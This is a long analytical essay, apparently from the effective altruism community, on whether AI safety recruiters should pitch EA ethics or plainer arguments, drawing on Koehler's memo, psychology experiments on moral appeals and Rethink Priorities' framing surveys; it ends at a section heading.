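### Koehler's case for a moral movement

By 2025 AI safety had its own institutions, and 80,000 Hours had shifted its focus to helping people work on AI. Arden Koehler, who directs the charity's web programme, argued in a memo that year that her team should keep teaching EA ideas and sending people to the EA community, for the sake of the work on AI. She was speaking for herself rather than for the charity.

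Part of her case is that nobody yet knows what will make AI go well. Some dangers, such as a small group using AI to seize power, have only recently become prominent, and researchers are still working out what the problem is. The field therefore needs people who can keep rethinking what they are doing, and she thinks EA is fairly good at producing them.

Koehler also expects advanced AI to raise moral questions on which common sense gives little guidance, such as whether AI systems should have rights and whether it would be good for the United States to win a race to build the most powerful ones. She argues that people can behave well without much explicit moral reasoning when they have long experience of similar situations, but here they will have none. Someone who commented on a draft of the memo thought the present was a brief period in which people could do without EA. In the past they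 needed unusual views to see that AI mattered, and soon they will face enormous decisions about what kind of future to create. *Why EA Community building* makes much the same argument, while accepting that some talented people would like an AI safety pitch and dislike an EA one.

Her remaining argument is that AI offers a great deal of money, power and excitement, and a moral community can help people resist these temptations by rewarding them for doing the right thing instead of the lucrative one. MacAskill (2025), in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, estimates that someone starting in technical AI safety at some employers could earn around $1 million a year, including equity. Another effective altruist has suggested that the community influences people through status, which they seek wherever they are. Effective altruists used to give it to those who were frugal, principled and serious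 about existential risk, so even people chasing status ended up doing useful things. In the wider world it goes to people who build better products or take up fashionable issues.

But that mechanism works only while the community admires the right things. One critic replied to Koehler that EA's AI safety work had become a talent programme for the AI company Anthropic, and that young members were afraid to disagree with it. Another commenter thought that belonging to one friendly community had made people less willing to oppose the AI companies. In EA's defence, someone who had worked on several safety projects said that effective altruists seemed to make up less than a quarter of most trust and safety teams at leading AI companies, but over 80% of the people on the least glamorous projects. These are all impressions, but if the critics are right, recruits now go to AI companies out of the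 same wish for approval that once kept them frugal.

An interest in ethics doesn't guarantee good conduct either. Bankman-Fried was one of the movement's most prominent members, as Koehler acknowledges. What someone gave up or changed may be a better signal. One of her readers argued that if a person spent years in EA before moving to AI, and was willing to switch causes along the way, that is some evidence they aren't in it for power. Joining an EA group as a student today is much weaker evidence, because it might lead to a job at an AI company.

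People who read Koehler's draft also disagreed about how EA's ideas affect newcomers. One thought that teaching the ideas achieves little unless a person is already inclined toward them, and that most of the benefit comes from filtering people and connecting the right ones. Koehler thinks the teaching often makes a difference too. If the ideas change people, a recruiter can begin with AI and teach the ethics later, but if they mainly filter, a course that begins with AI will admit people whom later reading won't change.

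Koehler considered whether another community could do the job. She thinks rationalists are more interested in reasoning well than in doing good, and AI safety professionals spend less time questioning their priorities. A new movement built for the purpose might be better than EA, but she doubts anyone could create one in time.

### Are effective altruists better at the work?

MacAskill reports that others have argued to him for a stronger claim, that even within AI safety, people with an EA outlook tend to have far more impact than other people. He says they look for important problems that almost nobody is working on and will make personal sacrifices. His example is Daniel Kokotajlo, who gave up a large part of his family's wealth so he could speak freely.

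If the claim is right, a pitch that brings in fewer people could still do more good. But the evidence for the claim is thin. MacAskill says many of his examples are too sensitive to publish and instead quotes Caleb Parikh's list of thirteen influential people whom Parikh considers at least close to EA, including Nanda and Yudkowsky. Parikh admits that he knows a lot of effective altruists, that some people on the list wouldn't call themselves EAs, and that he doesn't rate all of their work equally highly.

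Even a perfect list would be hard to interpret. Effective altruists had years to gain experience and found organisations while few other people took AI risk seriously, so they would be prominent now even if they were no more talented than later arrivals. Judgements about which work is most valuable also depend on one's values. One commenter noted that the result is unsurprising if "top-tier" work means research on preventing catastrophe at institutes that EA helped to fill. Research on AI's cultural biases or its effects on jobs probably involves far fewer effective altruists.

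### Forgetting what the work is for

In *The Soul of EA is in Trouble*, Matt Reardon worries about what happens to people and organisations after they drop the ethics. Like a politician who compromises to win office and then forgets why he wanted it, an AI safety organisation may work on uncontroversial problems to gain influence, hire people who like those problems, and later find that its staff don't want to work on anything else. Reardon doesn't think every group should advertise its EA origins. He grants that specific labels can have negative associations, and that organisations founded by effective altruists have gained talent and connections by moderating their message.

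His most concrete evidence comes from BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety. A summary in its reading list covered discrimination, copyright and privacy before reaching the risks he cares most about, and he several times met graduates of the course who seemed unaware of existential risk. If this is common, it is a bad result for a course on AI safety. But these graduates lacked information about the danger, which they would have got from the first minute of Nanda's pitch, without any moral philosophy.

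Reardon also describes a partly fictional retreat, held by a former EA group under a neutral name, at which only three or four of about 25 people were vegetarian or vegan. He would have expected around 70% in earlier years. He takes feeling cut off from vegans as a warning that one may no longer be aiming at the good. A reader who agreed with much of the essay replied that treating veganism as a moral signal was one of the things that had most put them off EA.

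Reardon saw the new focus at 80,000 Hours as the clearest example of the trend. Koehler replied that the charity had always aimed at some stand-in for doing good, previously career changes in general and now people helping AI go well. Her team still wanted to teach readers to think about impact as effective altruists do, and accepted that this would make the website more complicated and lose some readers. Reardon still thought the whole movement was rushing to put its conclusion ahead of the reasoning, and doubted that even Koehler could give people both.

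OllieBase, a commenter on Zabel's memo, drew on the movement's history to argue that it should keep teaching its reasoning. Suppose effective altruists in the early 2010s had stopped explaining their principles and told people only that some charities are extremely effective and that giving to them is a huge opportunity. People would still have donated, but the movement might have taken far longer to recognise AI as a priority. Pitching only AI today could make it just as slow to notice the next priority. Jelle Donders shared MacAskill's worry that people recruited only for existential risk would be less able to adapt when priorities changed.

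The history supports part of this argument. Yudkowsky and Bostrom were writing about the dangers of AI before EA had a name, so people outside the movement would have found the problem anyway. EA's principles allowed many people who had joined to fight poverty to switch to AI. The ability to switch causes is useful to a movement, but not every recruit needs it. As Zabel notes, people with no interest in EA do much of the valuable work in global health and farm animal welfare. She partly persuaded OllieBase, because EA's priorities had not changed much recently.

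### Reasons that don't match the work

A recruiter can persuade someone to care about AI with one argument and then give her work that only another argument supports. Suppose a recruiter tells Nadia that AI will transform society within her lifetime, so people should start shaping it now. Nadia agrees and says she would like to stop AI from discriminating against people and keep it out of weapons. The recruiter is worried about systems that pursue goals nobody intended, so he finds her a project on training AI systems with human feedback. Nadia has never heard the argument for worrying about this, and by the reasoning she accepted, she should be campaigning against military AI instead.

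Two effective altruists who discussed a case like this agreed that the recruiter can start with a general argument that AI is important, but must then explain what exactly might go wrong so that the recruit can decide which problem to work on.

A pitch based on survival needs the same care, because it gives Nadia a reason to stop AI from killing people but much less reason to work on the rights of AI systems, or on making a future that is already safe a good one. Barnes points out that a longtermist may care more about the last of these. If humanity avoids a catastrophe but achieves only 1% of what it could have, 99 times as much value as it achieved is still at stake. The goals can also conflict. Zabel could imagine that protecting the wellbeing of digital minds might someday make it harder to keep AI under control. She wrote that this makes recruits who care only about existential risk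 less useful to effective altruists than otherwise similar people who share EA's values, but she didn't think it outweighed the case for recruiting them.

How much a recruit's ethics matter therefore depends on the job. An engineer who tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour can do it well out of fear, curiosity or a wish to be paid. The people who decide what an organisation should work on can go wrong in more ways. Koehler similarly thinks EA's way of thinking is especially important in jobs with a lot of influence over an organisation's direction, and in those where it is easy to do great harm by accident, such as jobs at AI companies. MacAskill would add work on problems that few people work on yet, such as AI rights, for which there are almost no training programmes.

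### Recruits who go on to build more powerful AI

Anyone pitching AI safety has to explain that AI may become extremely powerful, and some listeners will want to help build it. In a satirical dialogue about the field, one person tells another about the abundance superintelligent AI could bring. The second struggles for years to become an AI researcher, and the first then says that this makes matters worse.

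A plainer pitch could do harm even while filling more safety jobs, if it also brings in more people who later drift into capabilities work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a recruiter could give either pitch to 1,000 listeners. The ethical pitch recruits 10 people, of whom 8 stay in AI safety and 2 leave. The plainer pitch recruits 50, of whom 15 stay and 35 leave. Assume that everyone who leaves goes into capabilities work, and that each undoes a fraction *h* of the good that one safety career does. The ethical pitch is then worth 8 − 2*h* safety careers, and the plainer one 15 − 35*h*.

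| Share of a safety career that each leaver undoes (*h*) | Ethical pitch | Plainer pitch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 8.0 | 15.0 |
| 0.1 | 7.8 | 11.5 |
| 0.212 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| 0.5 | 7.0 | −2.5 |

The plainer pitch brings in 7 more people who stay and 33 more who leave, so it is better only if *h* is below 7/33, or about 0.21. If *h* is above about 0.43, the plainer pitch does more harm than good.

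The assumption that every leaver goes into capabilities work is extreme. If only one in five did, and the rest did nothing that affected AI, the break-even value would be five times as high. To reach it, each leaver who went into capabilities would have to undo more than a whole safety career. Someone who would have built AI systems anyway shouldn't count against the pitch that recruited them. But the example treats everyone who stays as equally useful. If those who stayed after the ethical pitch each did twice as much good as those who stayed after the plainer one, the ethical pitch would win even with *h* at zero.

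Nobody seems to have measured *h*. One defence of training programmes that lose some people to capabilities work rests on the relative sizes of the two fields. Suppose there are 1,000 safety researchers and 10,000 capabilities researchers, again invented numbers, and a programme adds 500 people to each. Safety grows by 50% and capabilities by only 5%, so the ratio of capabilities to safety researchers falls from 10:1 to 7:1. If that ratio is what matters, one extra capabilities researcher offsets about a tenth of a safety career, which is below the break-even value. But the ratio may be the wrong measure. If safety researchers mainly need time, anyone who speeds up AI development leaves all of them with less.

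There also seem to be no published figures on how many listeners each kind of pitch recruits to AI safety, or how many of them stay. Field experiments in other occupations have measured how a pitch changes who applies, but the results may not carry over to AI safety.

The closest available figures on what happens to recruits come from MATS, a research training programme, and don't separate people by the pitch that first interested them. For *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024), 72 people from the first four programmes, 46% of the total, answered a survey in early to mid 2024. Of these, 78% were working on AI alignment or control, or doing alignment research independently. Most of the others had not gone into capabilities work. The analysis mentions three alumni who had, at most about 4% of respondents, and one of them described a job that included alignment. Another former participant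 was doing academic research on a different subject and thinking about alignment in their spare time.

More than half of the alumni didn't reply, and people who have left the field may be less likely to answer questions about it. *Where do MATS alumni go?* describes a later MATS survey, which had 123 respondents in 2025, but MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were much more likely to take part. According to its recruiting notice, *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, about 80% of alumni now work directly in AI safety or security. MATS chooses its participants from people who already want to do this research, so its figures are weak evidence of how many of the 50 people in the example would stay.

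## Psychological experiments on moral appeals and the people who make them

Suppose a recruiter tells Nadia that he left a well-paid job for AI safety because he could do the most good there. She might take this as a criticism of her own plans. She might like him but resent the suggestion that she owes her career to strangers. Or she might wonder whether someone who calculates how many lives a career could save would ever put a friend first. Psychologists have tested versions of these reactions, though with vegetarians, shoppers and donors rather than AI safety recruiters.

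### Obligation and opportunity

*The Threat Response to Effective Altruism*, an essay by someone who used to promote EA on the street as a law student, starts from the observation that nearly everyone believes they are a good person. Most people think of morality as a low bar, and they find that comforting. They have to compete over looks, money and jobs, but anyone can be honest and kind to the neighbours. When an energetic Ivy League student tells them that being good takes ambition too, they defend themselves by deciding that kindness is what makes a good person and that paying for mosquito nets is irrelevant.

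The author thinks listeners infer a duty even when the speaker hasn't mentioned one, because church and philosophy classes have taught them that moral arguments are about obligations. Someone commented under an introductory talk by Ajeya Cotra that they were kind to the people around them and that this was good enough.

Obligation framing presents good works as a duty that it is wrong to neglect, while opportunity framing presents them as worthwhile but optional. The author uses a strong form of opportunity framing, describing EA as a hobby that some people have and avoiding the phrase "doing good". Some listeners won't find the hobby appealing, but the author guesses that hardly any of them would have accepted the argument from duty.

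One reader, who had become a vegetarian and a monthly donor partly because of EA arguments, replied that the thought that doing more would be admirable but not required had worked, along with a little guilt, while the talk of maximising good and the hobby framing had not. This is still an opportunity framing, but a moral one, and it seems better suited to AI safety than the hobby framing. A recruiter who believes that AI could kill everyone can hardly call preventing that a hobby without hiding what she thinks.

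The essay draws on conversations and acknowledges that the obligation framing worked on many of the most committed effective altruists. They may have been unusually willing to feel guilty or, as the essay suggests, interested enough in the ideas to put up with the guilt.

### Do-gooder derogation

Experiments offer some evidence that people turn against those who make them feel judged. Monin, Sawyer and Marquez (2008), in *The Rejection of Moral Rebels*, had participants make a speech against their own views. These participants disliked someone who had refused on principle to make it. People who hadn't been involved preferred the refuser to someone who had made the speech.

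In another version, participants had to pick the most likely burglar from three suspects, and the descriptions pointed to the only black man. Observers preferred a person who refused to choose and called the task offensive. Participants who had already accused the black suspect disliked that person, apparently because they expected the refuser to dislike them.

If people reject the refuser to protect their self-image, boosting their self-image first should make them more tolerant. Monin and colleagues found this effect when they had some participants write about a time they had shown a quality they valued. The Reproducibility Project, which repeated 100 published psychology experiments, did not find it. *Resenting moral rebels* (Reinhart, 2017) reports that the repeat had 75 online participants, only 55 of them in the two groups relevant to this question. A sample that small had a good chance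 of detecting the effect only if the difference was about three-quarters of a standard deviation or more, which is large for a study of this kind.

The replication also differed from the original in ways that could have weakened the effect. *Confounds in “Failed” Replications* (Bressan, 2019) reports that the typical essay was 29 words long, compared with 112 in the original, and that the supposed fellow participant was typically 15 years older or younger than the person judging him. Bressan has a personal stake, because the project also failed to replicate one of her studies. Her objections are good reasons to treat this replication as uninformative, but they don't confirm the original result. The replication also had no uninvolved observers, so it did not test whether only people who have gone along with something resent those who refuse.

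Minson and Monin (2011), in *Do-Gooder Derogation*, asked 47 meat-eating students for the first three words that came to mind about vegetarians, and 47% of the students gave at least one negative word, such as "preachy" or "self-righteous". On a seven-point scale, the students rated vegetarians 0.32 points more moral than meat-eaters, but they thought vegetarians would put the gap at 2.89 points. The larger the gap they expected vegetarians to see, the more negative their words tended to be.

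This correlation could have arisen because people who already disliked vegetarians assumed the worst about them. So in a second study, with 255 students, Minson and Monin asked half the participants four questions about how vegetarians would judge them before asking what they thought of vegetarians, and reversed the order for the other half. Participants who first considered how they would be judged rated vegetarians slightly worse, by 0.17 points on a seven-point scale, or about a third of a standard deviation. They still rated vegetarians slightly favourably.

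Meat-eaters also overestimated how harshly vegetarians judged them. In a follow-up with 67 people, on a scale from −3 (extremely immoral) to 3 (extremely moral), meat-eaters expected vegetarians to rate them at −1.14, but vegetarians rated them at −0.33. If people overestimate effective altruists' disapproval in the same way, a recruiter could partly correct this by saying that she doesn't think less of people who choose other work.

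People who think less of someone for taking a moral stance don't always reject the stance itself. The students who rated vegetarians worse were, if anything, slightly less keen on eating meat afterwards. Minson and Monin had not predicted this, and the difference became statistically significant only after they adjusted for how students had rated vegetarians. They speculate that insulting vegetarians relieved the threat, so the students felt less need to defend meat. Zane, Irwin and Reczek found the opposite in 2016. Shoppers who had chosen not to learn how their clothes were made belittled those who did want to know, and were then less willing to support ethical products themselves.

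### When moral arguments beat selfish ones

*When Do Morally Motivated Innovators Elicit Inspiration Instead of Irritation?* (Bolderdijk, Brouwer and Cornelissen, 2018) reports the experiment closest to a choice between an ethical and a self-interested pitch. Participants learned about shops that sell food without packaging, then saw a Facebook post by Tim, a fictitious student who had signed a petition for more of these shops. In one version he had signed to help the environment, and in the other because he could save money by buying only what he needed.

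Before they saw the post, half the participants had to say whether they would sign the petition and share it online. Most said no. The other half were not asked. The figures are participants' ratings of Tim out of seven.

| Participants | Tim wants to help the environment | Tim wants to save money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Had just declined to sign | 4.41 | 5.08 |
| Had never been asked | 5.65 | 4.98 |

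The moral argument made Tim less popular among people who had just refused to do what he did, and more popular among everyone else. Participants' interest in the shops followed the same pattern, but neither difference between the two versions of Tim was statistically significant on its own.

On her first evening at an EA group, Nadia probably resembles the people who had never been asked, because she hardly knew AI safety work existed and so hasn't turned it down. A programmer who heard the arguments three years ago and took a job in advertising is more like the people who had declined, and an ethical pitch is riskier with him. Bolderdijk and colleagues suggest that people in Tim's position could soften the threat by saying that the choice works for them and that others are free to decide, but they didn't test this.

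The researchers analysed 214 people and left out 19 who agreed to sign, because they wanted to study people who had chosen differently from Tim. A recruiter would be most interested in those 19, since she needs only a few people to join and doesn't need most of her audience to like her. Her average rating can fall while the number of enthusiasts rises. She also has some reason to worry about whom she offends, since earlier research that Bolderdijk and colleagues cite found that people who care strongly about morality are especially likely to take offence at do-gooders.

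Recruiters who avoid any hint of obligation may make a worse impression. *How Donor Motives Shape Third-Party Perceptions* (2026) describes seven studies in which a total of 1,690 participants judged people who had made identical donations out of either justice or generosity. When the donors explained their own motives, participants rated those who cited generosity as less moral, less warm, less competent and more concerned with their reputation than those who cited justice. A recruiter who says he gave up his salary out of generosity may therefore seem to be showing off, even though he has demanded nothing of the listener.

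### Trust in people who calculate

The essay *Less Utilitarian Than Thou* suggests that people are repelled by the idea of making moral calculations because it mixes the sacredness of human lives with mathematics. Psychologists have studied a related reaction to consequentialists, who judge an act only by its consequences. Several experiments have found that people distrust someone who would sacrifice one innocent person to save several others. It is reasonable to distrust a friend who would do this, because they might be willing to sacrifice you.

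In *The costs of being consequentialist*, Everett, Faber and colleagues (2018) also tested reactions to impartiality, the idea that everyone's wellbeing matters equally. This is more relevant to effective altruism than sacrificing people, which few effective altruists propose. In the first study, 192 people read about one of two dilemmas. Janet could spend her weekend cheering up her lonely mother or rebuilding houses for flooded families. Susan had won $2,000 and could either fix her grandson's car or buy mosquito nets for strangers. Some participants read that the woman helped her relative, others that she helped the strangers.

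Participants thought the woman who helped strangers was less loyal (4.64 out of 7, versus 6.55 for the one who helped her relative) and would make a worse friend (5.05 versus 6.10). But they thought her equally moral and equally good as a boss, and they preferred her as a political leader. Across four studies with 2,086 participants, Everett and colleagues found a strong preference against people who would harm one person to save many. They found a weaker preference against impartial people as friends and spouses, but not as political leaders.

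Whether this matters for recruitment depends on what the recruiter offers. If it is a job, Nadia may not care that her boss would spend his weekends helping strangers. But an EA group also offers a circle of friends, and doubts about their loyalty could put her off. The dilemmas also force a choice between relatives and strangers. An AI safety pitch needn't do that, though it comes closer if the recruiter tells Nadia that people in the far future matter as much as her parents.

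In *Does maximizing good make people look bad?*, Montealegre, Bush and colleagues (2025) found across seven studies that participants saw donors who deliberate about cost-effectiveness as less moral and less desirable as social partners than donors who empathise with the people they help. Similarly, Caviola, Schubert and Greene's 2021 review cites a finding that people approve more of donors who follow an emotional connection than of those who follow measures of effectiveness. Everett and colleagues' participants had not thought Janet or Susan less moral for choosing strangers, so how someone decides may affect these moral judgments more than whom she helps.

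Montealegre and colleagues also found that people expect this penalty. When the researchers drew attention to reputation, participants became more likely to give to causes that evoke more empathy but do less good per dollar. Nadia could therefore have nothing against effective altruists and still stay away because of what her friends would think.

The stereotype of effective altruists as cold calculators seems mostly wrong. *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism* (2026) covers effective altruists, people who had donated an organ to a stranger, and ordinary adults. Among the effective altruists, those with greater empathic ability gave more to effective causes. But people who have never met an effective altruist can judge them only by the stereotype.

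A related 2025 study, *Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism*, bears on whether recruiters should select people by their ethics. Effective altruists who endorsed impartiality more strongly also had stronger altruistic attitudes, but they were no more likely to choose the higher-impact cause when real money was at stake. Effective altruists with a wider circle of moral concern were more likely to choose it. Views on impartiality may vary too little among effective altruists for an effect on giving to show up. Still, the result is a reason for caution about screening recruits by asking whether they agree with the principle.

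Participants in all these experiments judged people and acts, usually within minutes and from a few lines about a stranger, and none had to choose a career. Someone might dislike a recruiter and still join a research group he has nothing to do with, or admire him and work at a bank. The experiments make it plausible that an ethical pitch puts some people off, but we can't infer from them how many of those people would otherwise have done the work.

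### How many people share the moral premises

A listener who isn't irritated by a pitch can still disbelieve its assumptions. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked 183 Americans about human extinction, and 78% called it bad. On seven-point scales, participants strongly agreed that it needs to be prevented (6.0 on average) and that they have a moral obligation to prevent it (5.7). Agreeing to an obligation in a survey doesn't require acting on it, but these answers suggest that most people already accept the moral premise of the case from ordinary concern. The demanding longtermist case also needs the premise that the world gets better if a happy person comes into existence, and on that question participants averaged 4.5, close to the midpoint.

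Schubert and colleagues tested whether people think extinction is far worse than a disaster that leaves survivors. They adapted Parfit's comparison, replacing his catastrophe that kills 99% of people with one that kills 80%. They asked participants which difference is greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dying, or the one between 80% dying and everyone dying. Someone who chooses the second thinks extinction is uniquely bad. The table gives the share who chose the second difference, among participants who had ranked no catastrophe as best and extinction as worst.

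| What participants read | British public | US public | Oxford students |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The three outcomes only | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| A reminder that survivors could have a long future | 50% | 39% | not tested |
| A statement that this future would be wonderful | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Most people start out closer to Nanda's view than to Parfit's, apparently because they are thinking about the victims. When the catastrophe left people unable to have children instead of killing them, the British figure rose to 47%. The American figure rose to 29%, which was not a statistically significant increase.

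Most of a general audience will disagree with a recruiter who takes it for granted that extinction is uniquely bad, but a short reminder about the future roughly doubles the share who agree. Agreement is highest when people are told that the future will be free of war, crime and depression, which no honest recruiter can promise. University students may be easier to convince than the public, since more of the Oxford students agreed without any prompting. In the British and American samples, people who did better on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers were more likely to agree.

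Syropoulos, Law and Young (2024), in *Longtermist Education Interventions Increase Concern for and Action to Protect Future Generations*, estimate that just under 25% of people could be called longtermists. They count anyone who scores at least 75 out of 100 on questions about both the near and the distant future. This measure is generous, since it is much easier to agree that future people matter than to rank them above other priorities.

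They also tested whether arguments for longtermism can change minds. In the most careful of their three experiments, 844 Americans watched ten minutes of either a lecture by MacAskill on longtermism or an Oxford philosophy lecture on another subject. Average agreement with longtermism was 71 out of 100 after MacAskill's lecture and 66 after the other one. In an earlier experiment with 969 people, those who watched MacAskill's lecture pledged more of a possible $10 prize to a longtermist fund than those who filled in a personality questionnaire. So did those who read four pages of his book and wrote a short reflection on them. Both differences were about a fifth of a standard deviation.

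The third experiment also included a task somewhat like work. Participants could search pages of numbers for those with an odd first digit and an even second digit, and each page they completed earned money for the longtermist fund. Both groups completed about 3.4 of 15 possible pages, so the lecture made no measurable difference to how much people did. Syropoulos and colleagues stress that people with stronger longtermist beliefs completed more pages, and argue that the lecture increased effort indirectly by strengthening those beliefs. But people with such beliefs may simply be more willing to do tedious things for charity.

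This result gives little reason to hope that ten minutes of philosophy will recruit people to AI safety work, though MacAskill's lecture didn't make people do less either. The control group heard about a different philosophical topic, so this experiment didn't test the substitution claim. To test it, researchers would have to compare the lecture with an equally good talk whose only message is that AI might kill everyone alive.

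### Different ethics instead of less

A recruiter whose moral argument fails could try one based on values the listener already holds before giving up on moral appeals. The psychologists Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer call this moral reframing. In their work on environmental attitudes, American conservatives responded better to a moral argument for environmental protection based on keeping nature pure than to one based on protecting it from harm.

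In AI safety, reframing would mean replacing the premise about future generations with one the listener already accepts. A religious student might care about looking after God's creation, and someone hoping to work for the US government might care about protecting the country. Neither has to accept total utilitarianism or think impartially about distant strangers. Bolderdijk and colleagues' results suggest that removing the ethics altogether could be a mistake with people new to a cause, since those participants liked Tim better when he talked about the environment than when he talked about money.

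How well a value supports an AI safety career depends on how many people it covers. A recruiter might appeal to Nadia's loyalty to her family, but even if the appeal moved her, one career could reduce her family's risk only slightly, which is too little to justify the career. Patriotism could justify it because it also covers the strangers in her country.

Feinberg and Willer measured political attitudes, which people can change without giving anything up, so reframing may do much less to influence a career decision. Reframing also requires the recruiter to know what the listener values. He can ask in a conversation, but he has to guess when designing a poster, and an appeal to patriotism that wins over one student may put off another.

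## Experiments on how the public responds to different framings

Effective altruists argued for years, with almost no data, about whether to recruit under the name "effective altruism", under "longtermism" or "existential risk", or for single causes such as AI safety. The survey team at Rethink Priorities, a think tank that does research for charities and their funders, offered to test how the public responds to these options. In its Manifund funding appeal, *Testing responses to “effective altruism”, “longtermism”, “existential risk” etc*, the team said the results could influence decisions as large as whether to stop promoting effective altruism and concentrate on other names or individual causes.

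### Three pilot studies

The team surveyed about 1,400 American adults, who rated on a seven-point scale how much they liked a movement that promotes giving resources to each of eight causes. For each cause, the team randomly showed respondents either a moderate description or one it expected to be more controversial. The moderate description of AI work was "Ensuring that advanced artificial intelligence is safe, through research and regulation." The more controversial one described the work as preventing threats from advanced AI that could lead to human extinction.

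People generally liked the controversial descriptions less. The drop was large for farmed animals, where the controversial version included campaigning against eating animal products. But respondents liked both descriptions of pandemic preparedness equally, even though one warned of "the destruction of humanity". So mentioning extinction doesn't always put people off. The researchers suggest that Covid had made such warnings about pandemics sound less alarmist.

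In another study, about 2,100 American adults rated effective altruism, longtermism and several related ideas. The researchers randomly assigned 690 of them to see only the names of the ideas, 696 to see only descriptions, and 710 to see both. They described global catastrophic risk reduction as a field aimed at reducing risks from threats such as pandemics, nuclear war and dangerous technologies. In describing longtermism, they called improving the long-term future a key moral priority and said this future could be hundreds or even thousands of years away.

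Longtermism did badly in all three groups. Respondents chose it most often as their least favourite item and least often as their favourite. Global catastrophic risk reduction did fairly well throughout. Most names got lower ratings on their own than with a description, mainly because more people gave a neutral answer. These people probably didn't know what the names meant, so an unexplained name on a poster may leave most people indifferent.

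The remaining study compared causes with movements. About 1,200 British adults rated AI safety, pandemic preparedness, global catastrophic risk reduction, climate change action, effective altruism, effective giving and longtermism, each presented with a name and a description. The table gives the four average ratings that Rethink Priorities quotes and its estimates of how many people would prefer AI safety to each alternative.

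| Idea or cause | Average rating out of 7 | Share expected to rate AI safety higher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI safety | 6.00 | |
| Global catastrophic risk reduction | 5.95 | 51% |
| Effective giving | 5.65 | 61% |
| Longtermism | 4.75 | 78% |

In the last column, 50% means that people liked two ideas equally. Effective altruism scored about the same as effective giving and slightly below AI safety. Respondents were also most interested in learning more about global catastrophic risk reduction and AI safety, and least interested in learning more about longtermism. Even longtermism scored above the neutral point of 4, so the typical respondent mildly approved of it.

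Forecasters on the prediction market Manifold correctly guessed the results for two of six questions, though the probabilities they gave implied they would get about four right. In three of the four misses, they expected effective altruism or effective giving to beat work on a catastrophic risk. In the other, they expected more people to want to learn about pandemics than about AI safety. This is a small test, since the researchers picked only questions they already knew had a clear answer, and most concerned the same British survey. Still, it gives recruiters a reason to be wary of their hunches about what outsiders like.

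### The missing comparison

Longtermism may have received low ratings because its description makes a moral claim, names no concrete danger, or places the benefits far in the future. The description of global catastrophic risk reduction differs on all three points, so comparing the ratings doesn't show which one mattered. The researchers also suspect that some people dislike words ending in "-ism" because they sound like ideologies.

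British respondents' preference for AI safety over effective altruism has a similar limitation. They rated AI safety as a cause and effective altruism as a general movement, but none of them rated AI safety as an EA group presents it, which is how Nadia heard about it on her first evening.

None of the three studies kept the subject the same and changed only its moral premises. To do that, researchers could give everyone the same description of AI safety, then tell a randomly chosen half that it matters because AI might kill everyone alive, and the other half that it matters because extinction would prevent countless future lives.

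In *Framing EA*, Moss (2025) reports a closer test of this for effective altruism as a whole. Americans gave less support to taglines about "doing good better" than to ones about "doing the most good", and were less interested in learning more after seeing them. A second experiment, with pairs of taglines that were otherwise identical, gave the same result. "The most good" is the more demanding goal, so this is some evidence that talk of maximising doesn't always put strangers off. "Better" may imply that what people already do isn't good enough, and the meat-eaters Minson and Monin studied reacted badly when they expected that kind of criticism.

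All these respondents said what they liked or wanted to hear more about, but none applied for anything. Each person in the British study also rated every item and could compare them, so a student who sees only one poster might respond quite differently. Rethink Priorities acknowledges both problems and cautions against relying heavily on the pilots. It wants to show each participant a single realistic advert and record whether they are interested in joining a mailing list. According to Manifund, the team's next studies will probably compare AI with general EA framings more directly.

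The ratings also come from people who mostly had no opinion of effective altruism before the survey. They are evidence that the name and a one-sentence description don't repel strangers, but they may not predict the reaction of someone who hopes to work in Washington after the Defense Department's attacks on the movement in September 2026.

### Jobs, children and extinction

Political campaigners have tested messages meant to get people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to do something such as sign a petition or contact their representative. The 18 messages were divided equally among six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked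 the most and least compelling.

Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children, with existential risk last. The paper's lead authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI, and they conclude that campaigners should start with harms people can already picture. They offer psychological reasons why warnings of extinction might fail, such as people's tendency to avoid thinking about their own deaths, but acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that this happens with AI.

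This result can be reconciled with the British one, in which AI safety was among the most popular causes, because the two surveys made different comparisons. The British survey compared AI safety with other causes, while the American one compared several reasons to worry about AI. Existential risk could be the weakest of those reasons even if everyone supported AI safety. For example, a woman who took both surveys might give AI safety a 6 because she wants advanced AI to be safe, and longtermism a 4 because she has no strong view about the year 3000. Asked what would make her write to her representative about AI, she might then choose the message about her son's job.

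The method also can't show whether a message works at all, because respondents have to pick the most and least compelling messages on every screen, even if none of the messages would get them to sign a petition or all of them would. With only three messages per theme, one clumsy sentence can also lower a whole theme's average. This happened to mental health, where the negative average was due to one message in the voice of someone whose AI therapist had made them doubt reality.

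According to the paper's abstract, existential risk did worst "across all demographics". In the detailed results, it came last or second to last in most groups, but somewhat higher, though still only fourth of six, among people aged 18 to 24. University groups do most of their recruiting in this age range.

Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that people in AI safety are unusual. They write that warnings of mortal danger moved everyone in the field to act, but that many other people may be unable to engage with such warnings. If so, a message that fails in a public campaign, which needs many people to do something small, could still be the right one for recruiters, who need only a few people to change careers.

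Recruiters also should not assume that a threat to people's own livelihoods will move them. In the five-country poll that Trippenbach and colleagues draw on, 60% of students feared they would struggle to find work in a world with AI. But in the paper's focus groups, people who worried about their jobs seldom connected that worry with politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

A March 2024 experiment, described in UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, supports the same conclusion. The political scientists Anil Menon and Zhang told participants that AI would threaten jobs by 2026, 2030 or 2060. Participants given an early date were not significantly more alarmed than those given a distant one. People may choose job loss as the most compelling reason to act on AI without worrying more when the threat is nearer.

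### Making the danger believable

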